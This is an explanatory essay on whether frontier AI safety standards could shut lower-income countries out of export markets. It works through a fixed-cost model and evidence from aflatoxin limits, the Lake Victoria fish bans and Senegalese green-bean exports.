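# Could frontier AI safety standards become trade barriers for lower-income countries?

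## How a safety standard can keep a seller out of a market

Governments, AI companies and standards bodies are still writing safety standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which may be able to cause serious harm to the public. Some researchers and officials worry that these standards will also act as trade barriers against lower-income countries, meaning here the World Bank's low-income and lower-middle-income groups. The worry comes from trade in older products, where rules on pesticide residues or product safety protect buyers but have sometimes cost poorer countries export sales. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, estimates in *Invisible barriers are reshaping global trade* that least developed countries, a UN category made up mostly of low- and lower-middle-income states, forgo around 10% of their exports to the G20 because they cannot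 meet such requirements. Economists class these rules as non-tariff measures, which are any policies other than customs duties that affect trade.

AI has no such trade record yet, so people argue by analogy and disagree about which one fits. Some expect AI safety standards to shut out exporters in the same way. *Position* (2026), a paper on common technical protocols for AI governance, warns that safety standards can exclude small firms and firms from the Global South (a loose label, wider than lower-income countries) when they can't afford the compliance costs. Stephenson and Li (2026), in *How a new generation of trade barriers is reshaping global services*, list differing national AI rules among the new barriers to trade in services. Others argue that because mainly a few companies in the United States and China build frontier models, a rule aimed at those companies will hardly affect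 a software firm in Accra. There is also an old argument in development economics that a demanding foreign standard can push a poor exporter to improve.

Part of the dispute is over who writes the rules. Reuters reported in Dunya News (*Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026) that developing nations want a larger role in shaping AI rules. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) calls for the same role in technical standards, starting early in the drafting.

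### Standard, regulation and proof

A standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements or methods. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or a buyer demands it. A technical regulation sets requirements that a product, or the way it is made, must meet before anyone may sell it. Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection, audit or certification that shows a product meets a requirement.

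The Codex Alimentarius, an international collection of food standards, includes limits on how much of each pesticide may remain on a crop such as green beans. These limits are a standard, which governments can adopt, change or ignore. When an importing country writes a limit into law, that limit becomes a technical regulation in the sense used here (trade lawyers classify food safety rules separately), and beans that exceed it cannot enter. The laboratory test on a sample of beans is the conformity assessment. According to *Product Standards and Firms’ Export Decisions* (Fernandes, Ferro and Wilson, 2015), an exporter whose shipment fails can lose its whole value, pay to store and destroy it, and then face extra testing until several later shipments pass.

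If a company sells European employers a program for ranking job applicants, the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, treats the program as a high-risk AI system. The term covers systems used in listed sensitive areas or as safety parts of regulated products. *Position* describes the Act's requirements for these systems as stringent: conformity assessment, documentation, and monitoring after sale. Standards are separate, formally voluntary documents that explain how a company can satisfy the law. Conformity assessment means checking the program against the requirements and recording the result. Depending on the rule, the seller, the buyer or an independent certifier may do it. An AI evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold, counts as conformity assessment only when it checks a requirement set by a rule or contract.

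A voluntary standard can be as binding as a law because large buyers write standards into their supply contracts. The World Bank's *Leveraging Standards for Development Outcomes* notes that a product that meets regulations can enter a country but must also meet private standards to reach store shelves.

The World Trade Organization's (WTO) SPS Agreement covers food safety and animal and plant health measures. It lets countries protect health as long as their rules do not discriminate or disguise protectionism. The WTO's TBT Agreement covers technical regulations, standards and conformity assessment for goods, and encourages governments to build on international standards.

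### The fixed-cost model

Complying with a foreign rule costs money before the first sale. An exporter may have to buy equipment, retrain staff, hire a consultant or rewrite its documentation, and most of that cost is the same however much the firm sells. Let *F* be the fixed cost of compliance per year, *S* the firm's annual sales in the market, and *m* its margin, the share of each dollar of sales left after making and shipping the goods. Exporting is profitable only if *m* × *S* is greater than *F*, so the firm needs annual sales of more than *F* / *m*.

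All the numbers in this table are invented.

| US$ a year | Large exporter | Small exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in the market (*S*) | 5,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Margin at 20% (*m* × *S*) | 1,000,000 | 60,000 |
| Compliance cost (*F*) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Left after compliance | 900,000 | −40,000 |
| *F* as a share of sales | 2% | 33% |

Both firms face the same rule, but only one can afford to comply. In this example, a firm with sales below $500,000 a year doesn't export, however safe its product is. If the importing country replaced the rule with a 10% tariff, which the exporters paid out of their margins, the large firm would pay $500,000, five times its compliance cost, and the small firm would pay $30,000. Both would still make money and keep exporting. In the trade models that Fernandes and colleagues draw on, a fixed cost changes which firms export (economists call this the extensive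 margin) but not how much each remaining exporter sells (the intensive margin).

The usual real-world figure for *F* comes from *The cost of compliance with product standards for firms in developing countries*, by Maskus, Otsuki and Wilson. Fernandes and colleagues report it as an average of US$425,000, or 4.7% of value added, across firms in 16 developing countries, though some summaries, including one of the World Bank's, give it as a maximum. The average doesn't show how small firms fare, and a better guide to them is the case of Pakistan's surgical-instrument makers in the World Bank's *Reaching the Full Potential of Standards with Quality Infrastructure*. Small and medium-sized makers report costs of up to €200,000 in the first year and €30,000 a year after that to sell under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The small firms usually have no more than 20 employees and average annual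 sales of between €20,000 and €300,000.

If the firm at the top of that range sold everything to the EU at the invented 20% margin used above, it would earn €60,000 a year before compliance costs. After those costs, it would lose €140,000 in the first year and recover that loss in the sixth. For the firm at the bottom, the yearly compliance cost of €30,000 is more than its turnover. These costs are upper figures from interviews with the manufacturers' association, which has reason to stress them. Even if they were half as high, the smallest firms would have no financial reason to export.

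The model is a simplification because real rules also raise the cost of each unit, for example through more expensive inputs. That lowers *m* and can reduce sales even for firms that stay in the market. The evidence doesn't fit a pure fixed cost either. Fernandes and colleagues, using data on exporters from 42 developing countries, found that stricter pesticide limits abroad made firms less likely to export and lowered the value of what they exported. Fiankor, Kassa and Lartey, in *Trade Barriers or Catalysts?*, found that in three African countries standards had no effect on which firms exported but reduced how much they sold. So some of the burden probably comes through a lower *m*, and how much may vary by product and country.

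Exclusion does not always hurt buyers. *Quality Misallocation, Trade, and Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2020) models regulation as this kind of fixed cost and finds that it can make an economy more efficient by driving out low-quality firms. That conclusion assumes that low sales indicate low quality. A firm may also be small because it is new or because credit is scarce where it operates. In those cases, *F* screens firms by size, which gives the importing country no information about safety.

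### The cost of proof

So far *F* has covered the cost of meeting the rule. The exporter must also prove that it complies, and the World Bank counts this cost separately. It includes audits, auditors' travel, tests, the shipping of samples, and weeks of delay before the goods can go on sale. The split between the two costs varies a lot. For example, a farm that already grows organically may spend most of its compliance money on the certificate.

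Proving compliance costs more where there is no accredited laboratory nearby. Accreditation is a formal check that a tester or certifier is competent, and without it a foreign regulator has little reason to trust the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms in different countries each sell $600,000 a year into the same market at a 20% margin and pay *F* of $100,000, which leaves each with $20,000 before the cost of proving compliance. The first firm has an accredited laboratory in its own city and pays $5,000 for tests, so it keeps $15,000 and exports. The second ships samples abroad and pays a foreign auditor's fee and flights, for a total of $30,000. It would lose $10,000 by exporting, so it does not, though its goods may be identical.

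Overlapping standards add to exporters' costs. One textile manufacturer in Pakistan told the World Bank that it spends about US$5,000 a year on each of 15 sustainability standards and labels, or about US$75,000 in total, although many have similar criteria and separate audits. According to the World Bank, no data exist to compare such costs systematically between rich and poor countries. But the International Trade Centre (ITC) surveyed over 11,500 exporters and importers in 23 developing countries and traced most of the barriers they reported to a combination of requirements abroad and weak inspection or certification at home.

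Proof comes from a country's quality infrastructure, which the World Bank divides into four parts. The green beans need all four. Standardization provides the document that says how to sample the beans and measure the residue. Conformity assessment covers testing and certification, which here means a laboratory running the residue test. Accreditation is the outside check on the laboratory. Metrology provides the reference materials the laboratory uses to calibrate its instruments, so that measurements made in Addis Ababa and Hamburg agree. Limits on aflatoxin, a mould poison found in nuts and milk, depend on the same system. Where all four parts work, one test can be enough for many markets, because accreditation bodies that have signed international recognition arrangements accept results from one another's laboratories.

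Many poorer countries have few of the auditors and laboratories that firms need to show they meet a standard. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025*, Germany has more than 12,000 auditors for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), while Ethiopia has fewer than 100. The report's summary describes them more broadly as accredited auditors for ISO standards. Germany has far more firms to audit, so these raw counts overstate the shortage that a single Ethiopian firm faces. But Ethiopia has the larger population, and fewer than 100 auditors is very few for any country that wants its manufacturers to export. The shortage also tends to persist because few local customers pay extra for certified quality, which leaves little reason to invest in laboratories, and without laboratories the demand for certified quality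 does not grow.

AI would need a counterpart to each of the four parts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses how ready countries are for frontier AI risks, looks for features such as national AI standards, an AI safety institute, technical evaluation and the verification of compliance. Together these are close to a list of quality infrastructure for AI. Distance should be less of a problem than it is for beans, since a company can give a foreign tester access to its software over the internet. But the company would still have to pay for the test and get its result recognized. Measurement is the weakest part, because a tester cannot certify a system until someone sets the level it must reach. Ciuriak and Rodionova, in *Trading Artificial Intelligence*, written before the EU AI Act, noted that ISO's first overview of trustworthiness in AI did not specify how trustworthy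 a system should be, and that this level is a social and political choice.

### Intent and effect

The small exporter in the worked examples could be shut out without anyone intending it. A barrier is protectionist by intent when a government adopts a rule, or makes it stricter than safety requires, to shield its own producers. A rule excludes by effect when its purpose is honest but some sellers cannot afford to comply.

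The World Bank compared pesticide limits across countries and found that low- and lower-middle-income countries usually copy the Codex values, while the median limit in high-income countries is stricter. Richer consumers' wish for safer food explains part of the difference. The data also suggest that some governments tighten limits strategically, especially for crops that their own farmers can grow. Other studies the World Bank reviews show countries tightening technical regulations after a surge in imports. Still, *It's Not (Just) the Tariffs* (Taglioni and Kee, 2025), which calls the exclusion of exporters "regulatory sorting", concludes that it usually results from complicated rules that exporters have little capacity to comply with, rather than from explicit discrimination.

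Intent is hard to establish from outside, because a government that wants to shelter its farmers and one that wants cleaner food can publish the same limit. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A protectionist rule can be relaxed without reducing safety, but a rule that excludes sellers as a side effect may be set at the right level, in which case it is better to lower *F* or the cost of proof.

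AI companies may have their own motive to shape standards, since an incumbent that has already paid *F* gains if its smaller rivals have to pay it too. The World Bank cites reports that some large technology companies try to influence the coming AI standards by joining several national standards bodies, each of which has a vote in international forums, and by hiring local consultancies in countries where they have no office.

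### Rules on frontier developers and rules on AI products

People in this debate often confuse two kinds of AI rule. Rules on frontier developers apply to the company that trains the model, which typically must test it for dangerous capabilities, maintain safeguards and report serious incidents. Rules on products and services apply to a particular use of AI, such as hiring, lending or medical diagnosis. A program that ranks job applicants falls under the product rules whether it runs on the most powerful model available or on a small one that its seller trained. The EU AI Act contains both kinds, with one set of duties for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models, which probably adds to the confusion.

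Suppose a start-up in Nairobi builds the applicant-ranking program on top of an American company's frontier model and sells it to employers in Germany. The frontier rules apply to the American company, whose *F* is tiny compared with its revenues of billions of dollars. The product rules apply to the start-up, which is the small exporter in the table. It may have to pay again to sell in a second region because, as *Position* points out, a system classed as low risk in one jurisdiction may be classed as high risk in another.

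Evidence that product rules burden small exporters is therefore, on its own, of little use in judging standards for frontier models. Even if frontier rules reach only a few very large companies, product rules could still burden the start-up. The trade record that people cite as a warning is most relevant to the start-up, because food limits and medical-device rules are product rules.

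## The case that standards shut out poorer exporters: evidence from food and manufactured goods

People who argue that standards shut out poorer exporters usually begin with aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce on groundnuts (peanuts), maize and other crops, mostly in hot and humid places. High doses can kill, as in Kenya in 2004, when an outbreak made 317 people ill and 125 of them died. Small doses over many years can cause liver cancer, especially in people who carry the hepatitis B virus. Better drying and storage reduce the contamination but cannot eliminate it, so governments set a maximum level.

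The Codex maximum for groundnuts is 15 parts per billion (ppb) of total aflatoxins. *Aflatoxin Redux* (Xiong and Beghin 2010) treats this as roughly 10 ppb of aflatoxin B1, the most toxic kind. In April 2002 the EU introduced a B1 limit of 2 ppb for groundnuts that people eat directly. Until then member states had set their own limits, which ranged from 1 to 25 ppb and were mostly looser.

### The forecast of lost African exports

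Before the new limit took effect, three World Bank economists tried to work out what it would cost Africa. Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh (2001), in *A Race to the Top*, took trade between 15 European and 9 African countries from 1989 to 1998 and fitted a gravity model, the usual tool for explaining how much two countries trade. The basic idea is that richer countries trade more and distant countries trade less. The economists then added the aflatoxin limit as another possible influence. Norbert Wilson, who is not the John Wilson of the World Bank team, sets out the equation in *A review of empirical studies of the trade and economic effects*. In slightly simplified notation it is:

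ln *V* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ ln *Y*(importer) + *b*₂ ln *Y*(exporter) + *b*₃ ln *D* + *b*₄ *C* + *b*₅ *T* + *b*₆ ln *L* + error

Here *V* is the value of a product that one African country sells to one European country in a year, *Y* is income per person, *D* is the distance between the two countries, *C* marks a former colonial tie, *T* is the year, and *L* is the European country's limit on aflatoxin B1. The model also has a separate constant for each African country, to account for differences such as climate. The key number is *b*₆, which economists call an elasticity, meaning that if the limit is 1% lower, trade is about *b*₆% lower.

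Wilson and Otsuki (2003), in *Balancing Risk Reduction and Benefits from Trade in Setting Standards*, give *b*₆ as 1.1 for cereals, 0.43 for nuts and dried fruit, and 1.3 for groundnuts alone. In their model, if an importer cuts its limit from 5 to 2 ppb, its cereal imports fall to (2/5)^1.1, or about 0.36, of their previous level, a drop of nearly two-thirds. Its imports of nuts and dried fruit fall by about a third.

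The team applied these elasticities to 1998 trade. The table shows the resulting export values, calculated from the gains and losses that Norbert Wilson reports.

| US$ million a year | Cereals | Nuts and dried fruit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual exports to Europe, 1998 | 298 | 472 | 770 |
| Forecast if every importer used the Codex limit | 500 | 538 | 1,038 |
| Forecast under the new EU limit | 121 | 252 | 373 |

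The study is known for the figure of $670 million, which is the rounded gap between the two forecasts, or 64% of the Codex total. About $400 million of that is a drop from what Africa was actually selling. The other $270 million or so is trade that Africa would have gained only if Europe had loosened its limits to the Codex level. More than half of the $670 million comes from cereals, although most of the later debate has been about groundnuts.

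The economists weighed this loss against the gain in health. Using a risk assessment by a joint expert committee of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization, they calculated that the EU limit would prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year compared with the Codex limit. The EU then had about 380 million people, so the limit would prevent about one death there every two years. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, said that the rule cost Africa $670 million a year and might save one EU citizen every two years. "Surely a more reasonable balance can be found," he added (quoted in Wu 2024, *Food Chemistry 101*).

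*EU Food Safety Rule May Cost Africa $700 Million In Trade* (Kellerhals 2000), written for the US government, describes a version of the estimate in which Africa loses more than $700 million in trade and the rule saves two lives per billion people. Norbert Wilson's review puts the gain at 2.3 lives. These differences between versions don't change the argument much, since the benefit to Europeans is tiny in all of them.

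The benefit would be larger elsewhere. The expert committee estimated that cutting a limit from 20 to 10 ppb would prevent about 300 cases of liver cancer a year per billion people in a population where 25% carry hepatitis B, but only about two where 1% do. Researchers in *The Aflacontrol Project* (2012), which studied maize in Kenya and groundnuts in Mali, assumed that 11% to 15% of Kenyans carry the virus. So a strict limit would do far more good in Kenya than in most of Europe, and nuts that Europe refuses may do more harm if someone eats them locally. In Malawi, according to IFPRI's *Promoting exports of low aflatoxin groundnut from Malawi* (2015), 49% of the groundnuts on sale in local markets had more aflatoxin than is considered safe. (IFPRI is the International Food Policy Research Institute.)

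### What happened after the limit took effect

Xiong and Beghin (2012), in *Does European aflatoxin regulation hurt groundnut exporters from Africa*, extended the original dataset to 2006 for the same nine African countries, so that it included the 2002 change. They found no significant negative effect on African groundnut exports. The companion forecast for groundnuts, which Norbert Wilson also reviews, had been a 36% loss.

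Part of the explanation is that Otsuki and colleagues had only one reading of each country's limit, from a survey the FAO published in 1995, and assumed it held for the whole decade. They could therefore compare strict importers with lenient ones, but not measure what happened when an importer became stricter. Suppose a lenient importer also has old trading houses with contacts in West Africa. It will buy more African groundnuts than a strict importer without such firms, and the estimated effect of the limit will include the whole difference.

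Xiong and Beghin dealt with this by giving each importing country its own constant to account for its permanent differences from the others, so that they could use the 2002 change to estimate the effect of the limit itself. Without these constants, their estimate was close to the earlier result, with exports of edible groundnuts and groundnut oil falling by nearly 10% for every 10% cut in the limit. Once they added the constants, the effect was no longer statistically significant for any of the three groundnut products they examined, and its sign reversed for edible groundnuts.

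In Xiong and Beghin's data, 88% of the possible yearly flows of edible groundnuts between an African and a European country were zero. The earlier study had dropped these zeros, so it could not test whether the limit kept exporters out of a market altogether. Xiong and Beghin kept them and found that the limit had no significant effect on whether two countries traded at all.

A larger supply of groundnuts at home was associated with higher exports in every version of the model. This fits the results of crop testing in Africa. Some shipments are so contaminated that they would fail the Codex limit as well as the EU's. A shipment at 40 ppb, for example, fails a limit of 10 ppb as well as a limit of 2. In eastern Kenya, the Aflacontrol researchers found an average of 274 ppb in maize from farmers' fields, against a national legal limit of 10. The EU's extra strictness makes no difference to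 farmers whose crops are this contaminated, and better drying and storage would help them whichever limit the importer used.

Xiong and Beghin's result does not completely rule out harm to exports from the EU limit. They tested only groundnut products, while most of the forecast loss was in cereals, and they had only five years of data under the new limit. Their estimates for groundnut oil suggested a loss, though with wide uncertainty. One alternative method gave a large and significant loss for oil and an apparent gain for edible groundnuts, but they thought its results too extreme to be plausible. The Aflacontrol researchers found that aflatoxin rules had a significant effect on trade in groundnuts but not in maize, because maize producers found other buyers, such as animal-feed makers and countries with looser rules.

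The Aflacontrol team also think that some of the trade losses of the 1970s came from importing countries' first aflatoxin limits, which shut out the countries with the most contaminated crops. If that is right, a study that starts in 1989 cannot detect the loss, because those exporters had already left the market.

The $670 million is not a measured loss, although people still quote it as one. The more modest claim that a country with heavily contaminated crops has trouble selling to any buyer who tests them holds up better. How much this costs depends on what else the seller can do with the crop. Norbert Wilson objects that the gravity models ignore diversion, in which goods that a strict country refuses go to a less strict one, usually at a lower price. Malawi's groundnut exports, for example, grew by 18% a year in volume between 2004 and 2014, but relatively few of them reached high-value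 markets. The World Bank team had expected diversion to be difficult because the nine countries depended heavily on Europe.

Looser limits would not necessarily help the poorest exporters. Wilson and Otsuki report a study of beef and tetracycline, an antibiotic, in which a 10% stricter residue limit was associated with a 5.9% fall in imports. If all six importing countries in that study had moved to the Codex limit, total beef trade would have risen by 57%, but the gain would have gone to the rich exporting countries, and the low-income countries in the sample would have exported less.

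### The bans on fish from Lake Victoria

Lake Victoria's fisheries lost market access suddenly and visibly. Nile perch, a large freshwater fish, had become a major export for Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania, the three countries around the lake. Uganda's fish exports rose from just over $1 million in 1990 to more than $45 million in 1996, according to a study of the import bans for the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS).

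In 1997, Italy and Spain banned Ugandan fish after finding salmonella in it. Later that year, cholera broke out at landing sites around Lake Victoria, and the EU stopped all imports of chilled fresh fish. The third ban came after some fishers used insecticides to catch fish. Uganda itself restricted sales of fresh fish from the lake, and the EU then stopped imports from Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania, as Down To Earth's *East Africa* reported in May 1999. UNCTAD counts three EU bans on Ugandan fish, the last of which had ended by 2000.

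The total losses are hard to estimate. In 1996, Uganda exported just under $4 million of fish a month to all markets, so a complete stop would have cost that much for each month it lasted. But the cholera ban covered only chilled fish. In interviews for the *Lake Victoria Fisheries Research Project Phase II*, fishers and factory owners named the EU ban as the main cause of poverty among fishers.

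These bans differed from the fixed cost *F* in the first section because a firm could not regain access by spending money. The EU was judging each country's controls over the whole chain, from landing site to airport, so even a factory owner in Kampala with a spotless plant was shut out until the EU accepted those controls again. In Tanzania the army, the police and the fisheries ministry ran a joint operation against illegal fishing, and the minister used it to argue that the fish was safe. Uganda regained its permission to sell to the EU, which UNCTAD notes few least developed countries have. Lake Victoria's Nile perch exports were worth about $320 million in 2008, according to Pambazuka News' *Perched on a knife-edge*.

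People on both sides of the wider debate cite this recovery. Those who stress exclusion point out that a whole country's exporters lost their main market because of the actions of some fishers and a few landing sites. The hazards were real, though, at least for salmonella and insecticide, and the industry ended up larger. Its later problems have had less to do with standards. Benkenstein (2011) describes overfishing and widespread illegal practices on the lake, and UNCTAD adds competition from farmed salmon and cheap farmed fish from Viet Nam.

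### Manufactured goods and the US$425,000 figure

Groundnuts and fish carry naturally occurring hazards that manufactured goods such as shirts and switches mostly don't. For manufacturers, the main evidence is the World Bank's *Technical Barriers to Trade Survey 2001-2002*, which asked 689 firms in 17 developing countries about the foreign rules they faced and what it cost to comply. Economists still use the survey, and it is the source of the US$425,000 figure cited in many reports on standards.

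Maskus and colleagues calculated that figure as an average, equal to about 4.7% of value added. Later summaries introduced the confusion with a maximum. In the *World Development Report 2025*, the World Bank gives the number as a maximum ("up to") in the main messages at the head of one chapter, but as an average in the text of the same chapter.

The average is still a weak guide. Many firms skipped the questions on compliance, so at most 159 gave usable answers. Those firms were probably large, too. If $425,000 is 4.7% of value added, the typical one had a value added of around $9 million a year. A small workshop would pay less in dollars, but probably a larger share of its income.

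The certificate is usually the cheap part, though summaries also tend to call the whole $425,000 the cost of certification. The World Bank collected prices for certification to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. A small German company pays about $3,000 in total. In Ethiopia the cost ranges from $700 to $5,000, and in Bangladesh a firm can register for about $500. Most of the $425,000 must therefore go on things like new equipment, redesigned products and staff training.

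Maskus and colleagues also found that when the investment needed to comply rises by 1%, the cost of making each batch of goods rises by between 0.06% and 0.13%. If that held for large changes, doubling the investment would raise production costs by between 4% and 9%. That would be a serious loss for a firm with a 20% margin, and it comes on top of the fixed cost.

*Do standards matter for export success* (Chen, Otsuki and Wilson, 2006) used data on 619 firms from the same survey to test whether foreign rules affected how much firms exported. Testing procedures reduced exports by 9% and lengthy inspections by 3%. Firms were also 7% less likely to sell to more than three markets, because each market had its own requirements and the cost of meeting them did not fall as the firm grew. Firms that bought components from outside suppliers had more trouble meeting several standards at once, presumably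 because they had to check the suppliers' work as well as their own.

Testing and inspection are both part of the cost of proving that goods meet a standard. Harmonised standards and mutual recognition, under which countries accept each other's test results, aim to reduce that cost.

The survey records what firms said about their costs at one point in time, so all studies based on it can show that firms facing more testing export less, but not that testing is the reason. Firms in difficulty may also be the most likely to complain about testing. A later study of the same data by the same three economists linked meeting quality standards, as opposed to going through certification procedures, to higher exports and more markets. The survey also provides little information about firms that had already stopped exporting.

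### Which firms leave

Customs records fill that gap because they list each firm's exports year by year, so you can see when a firm stops selling to a country. Fernandes and colleagues (2019) matched these records for all exporters in 42 developing countries with the pesticide limits that 80 importing countries set for 243 farm and food products between 2006 and 2012.

The study measured how strict each pesticide limit was relative to the limit in the exporter's own country. A grower from a country with loose limits may have to change pesticides, spraying times and record-keeping to meet a tight foreign limit, while a grower who already meets a similar limit at home has little to change. Where the foreign limit was stricter relative to the home limit, firms already exporting elsewhere were less likely to enter the market, and firms already in it were more likely to leave. Both effects were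 stronger for smaller exporters, as the fixed-cost model predicts.

This is the best evidence for the exclusion view because it covers many countries and nearly all their exporters, follows firms over time, and does not rely on what firms say about their own costs. Its main limit is that it concerns only pesticides on food. The pattern also may not hold everywhere. In the three-country study by Fiankor and colleagues, standards reduced how much African firms sold but did not change which of them exported.

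Fontagné, Orefice and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method in *Product standards and margins of trade* (2013; journal version 2015). They used specific trade concerns, the complaints that governments raise in WTO committees about one another's measures, to identify the food and animal-health rules that exporters found most troublesome. When a country introduced such a rule, fewer French firms exported there, and those that continued sold less. Both effects were weaker for larger firms.

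The firms in that study were French and had access to some of the world's best laboratories and certifiers. This suggests that strict rules push small firms out largely because they are small, not because their countries are poor. A small firm in Senegal would also lack those laboratories, so one would expect it to fare worse, though Fontagné and colleagues did not test this.

The World Bank observes that many firms in developing countries avoid the most demanding markets and sell to easier ones. Burundi, for instance, sends most of its rubber to Peru, while Mexico's goes mainly to China, the United States and the EU. Burundi still earns something from rubber, but its producers miss the chance to sell to the most demanding buyers, who often pay more.

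### The spread of technical rules since the 1990s

Most of the studies above use data from before 2013, and exporters now face many more rules. The World Bank calculates that technical measures, meaning food safety rules, technical regulations and pre-shipment inspections, covered less than 15% of world trade in the late 1990s and nearly 90% by the 2020s. Governments notified the WTO of 587 new such measures in 1995 and 6,481 in 2024. Over roughly the same period, the average tariff that WTO members charge one another fell from 13.2% to 7.4%.

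These counts show how common the rules are, but not how much harm they do. A labelling requirement and a near-ban each count as one measure, and so does a harmless rule that every supplier already meets. A better guide is the ad valorem equivalent, the tariff that would reduce trade by as much as the rule does. High-income countries have the most rules, and by this measure theirs are also the most restrictive. The World Bank also reports that rich importing countries are especially prone to replace tariffs with technical measures, and that developing countries whose exports rely on cheap labour are more likely to face these measures.

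Small firms in poor countries are the least equipped to respond to standards. World Bank surveys show that larger firms and firms in richer countries are more likely to hold an internationally recognised certificate. Many buyers will only consider certified suppliers, so an uncertified firm may lose a sale without learning which requirement it failed.

In the same surveys, certified firms sell more than uncertified ones, and the advantage is largest in poorer countries. This seems to count against the case that standards shut out poorer exporters. But the World Bank cautions that better firms are more likely to seek certification, so part of the advantage probably existed beforehand. Nobody knows how many of the firms that could not afford a certificate would have prospered with one.

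## The case that standards help poorer exporters upgrade

Some economists who study the same food rules think the rules can help poorer exporters more than they hurt them. Economists call this the catalyst view. Jaffee and Henson argued in a 2004 World Bank paper, subtitled "Rebalancing the Debate", that the most successful exporting countries had used strict safety standards to move into better markets. Maertens and Swinnen (2006), in *Standards as Barriers and Catalysts for Trade and Poverty Reduction*, list examples including fruit and vegetables from Thailand and Kenya, shrimp from Thailand and Nicaragua, and spices from India. Exports of these goods grew quickly while food standards were rising.

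Suppose a supermarket buyer in Rotterdam wants green beans from growers he has never met. He can't see pesticide residue on a bean. Without a standard that both sides accept, he must inspect every new supplier or offer all of them a low price that allows for the bad ones. At that price, a careful grower earns no more than a careless one and has little reason to spend money on better practice. With a shared standard and a test he trusts, the buyer can choose from a list of certified growers instead of searching for good ones, and he can pay them more, which rewards their investment. The World Bank adds that standards pass on written know-how. It thinks certification helps firms in poorer countries more, because it gives foreign buyers a reason to believe their claims about quality.

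In the fixed-cost model of the first section, a standard only adds a cost, *F*. On the catalyst view, it also raises sales, *S*, and perhaps the margin, *m*. With the margin and compliance cost from the first section's example, the small exporter would have to raise its annual sales by 167%, from $300,000 to $800,000, to be as well off as before the rule. The large exporter, with sales of $5 million, would need an increase of only 10%. So even if certification brings in new customers, it is much more likely to cover its cost for a firm that was already large.

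Maertens and Swinnen argue that compliance usually costs less than people assume. They cite an estimate of 3% of the cost of growing export tomatoes in Morocco. For Nicaraguan shrimp, setting up the controls cost less than 3% of export value and maintaining them less than 1%. Failing to comply can cost far more. The EU's ban on Kenyan fish cut Kenya's fish export earnings by 37%, and in the mid-1990s Guatemala lost $35 million a year because US officials held its vegetables at the border.

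This is a good argument for complying once a rule exists, but it doesn't show that exporters gain from the rule, since without it they would have paid neither the compliance cost nor the penalty. The percentages are also for whole industries, and Maertens and Swinnen accept that the cost of complying can be very high for a small firm or a poor farmer.

The World Bank's evidence comes from 28 studies of firms that adopted a standard. All 12 results on sales growth were positive, as were 13 of 16 on profits, 7 of 9 on productivity and 4 of 6 on exports. The other two export results showed no significant effect. But most of these firms chose to adopt their standard, whereas a firm facing a new foreign regulation must comply or leave that market.

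Colombian coffee farmers in a quality programme run by Nespresso invest an extra $297 per hectare and spend an extra $0.11 per kilogram on running costs. They gross about $2.60 per kilogram, 10% more than other farmers. If the whole difference comes from a better price, they earn about $0.24 more per kilogram, or roughly $0.13 after the extra running costs. A hectare would then have to produce more than two tonnes of coffee to recover the investment.

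The World Bank treats South Korea as its model country. In the early 1960s, the South Korean government created a quality mark, legally required export inspections and favoured certified products in its own purchasing. The country later went from following international standards to helping write them. But its own government set those requirements as part of a long industrial plan, so the case is weak evidence that a rule written abroad would help a small exporter upgrade.

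### Green beans from Senegal

The main case study behind the catalyst view is about Senegal, which sells vegetables, mostly French beans, to the EU. In the early 2000s the EU added requirements on traceability, hygiene controls and heavy metals to its existing limits on pesticide residues. European retailers were also asking for EurepGAP, their own standard for farm practice, later renamed GlobalGAP. In *Trade, Standards, and Poverty*, Maertens and Swinnen (2009) studied how these requirements affected the people who grow the beans. In 2005 they interviewed nine exporting companies and surveyed 300 households in the main growing region.

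Exports rose sharply despite the new rules. The share of local households taking part in export production rose from 10% in 1992 to 40% in 2005. Until about 2000, most of the new households joined as contract farmers, who grow beans on their own land for an exporter that supplies seed and advice and promises to buy the crop. After 2000, the growth came from wage work on estates that the exporters ran.

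The standards were a major cause of this change. An exporter that has to trace every box of beans and prove how each field was sprayed can control one estate more easily than hundreds of small plots. The seven largest exporters formed an association in 1999 to meet the traceability rules and obtain EurepGAP certificates, and agreed to try to grow at least half of their exports on their own estates. Four of the nine companies interviewed had cut the share they bought from contract farmers since they started exporting, and none had raised it. According to Rural 21, a magazine on rural development, small farmers' share of bean exports fell from 95% in 1999 to 52% in 2005.

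Contract farming raised a participating household's income by about 120%, and estate work raised it by about 60%. But the estate workers came from poorer, larger and less educated families, which had seldom won contracts, so the poorest gained more from the estates than they had from contract farming. In the 2006 working paper of *Trade, Standards, and Poverty*, Maertens and Swinnen estimate that vegetable exports lowered poverty in the region by about 12 percentage points and halved extreme poverty.

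These estimates compare the region with a hypothetical version that exports no vegetables, so they measure the effect of the exports rather than the standards. Under the old rules, exports might have grown just as fast, and more families might have kept contracts worth twice as much as the wages. Contract farmers also started with more land, which could explain some of the 120%. The study does show that tighter rules did not stop a poor country's exports from growing, and that poor families can gain even as small farms lose contracts.

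The quality of the estate jobs also matters, and the evidence on it is fairly encouraging. Colen, Maertens and Swinnen (2012), in *Private Standards, Trade and Poverty*, followed households in Senegal over several years and found that GlobalGAP certification raised daily wages and lengthened employment periods on bean and mango farms, but did not make workers' contracts more secure.

### Small growers in Madagascar and Kenya

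Exporters elsewhere kept their small suppliers. In Madagascar, a single company supplies five European supermarket chains with vegetables from more than 9,000 farmers, who grow them on plots of 0.01 to 0.05 hectares. Maertens and Swinnen report on a survey there by Minten, Randrianarison and Swinnen. The company employs about 300 field agents and visits 71% of its farmers at least once a week. For about a third of the farmers, the agents apply the chemicals themselves to keep residues within EU limits. Contract income makes up 47% of these households' cash earnings, and the hungry season before the harvest is two months shorter than it was.

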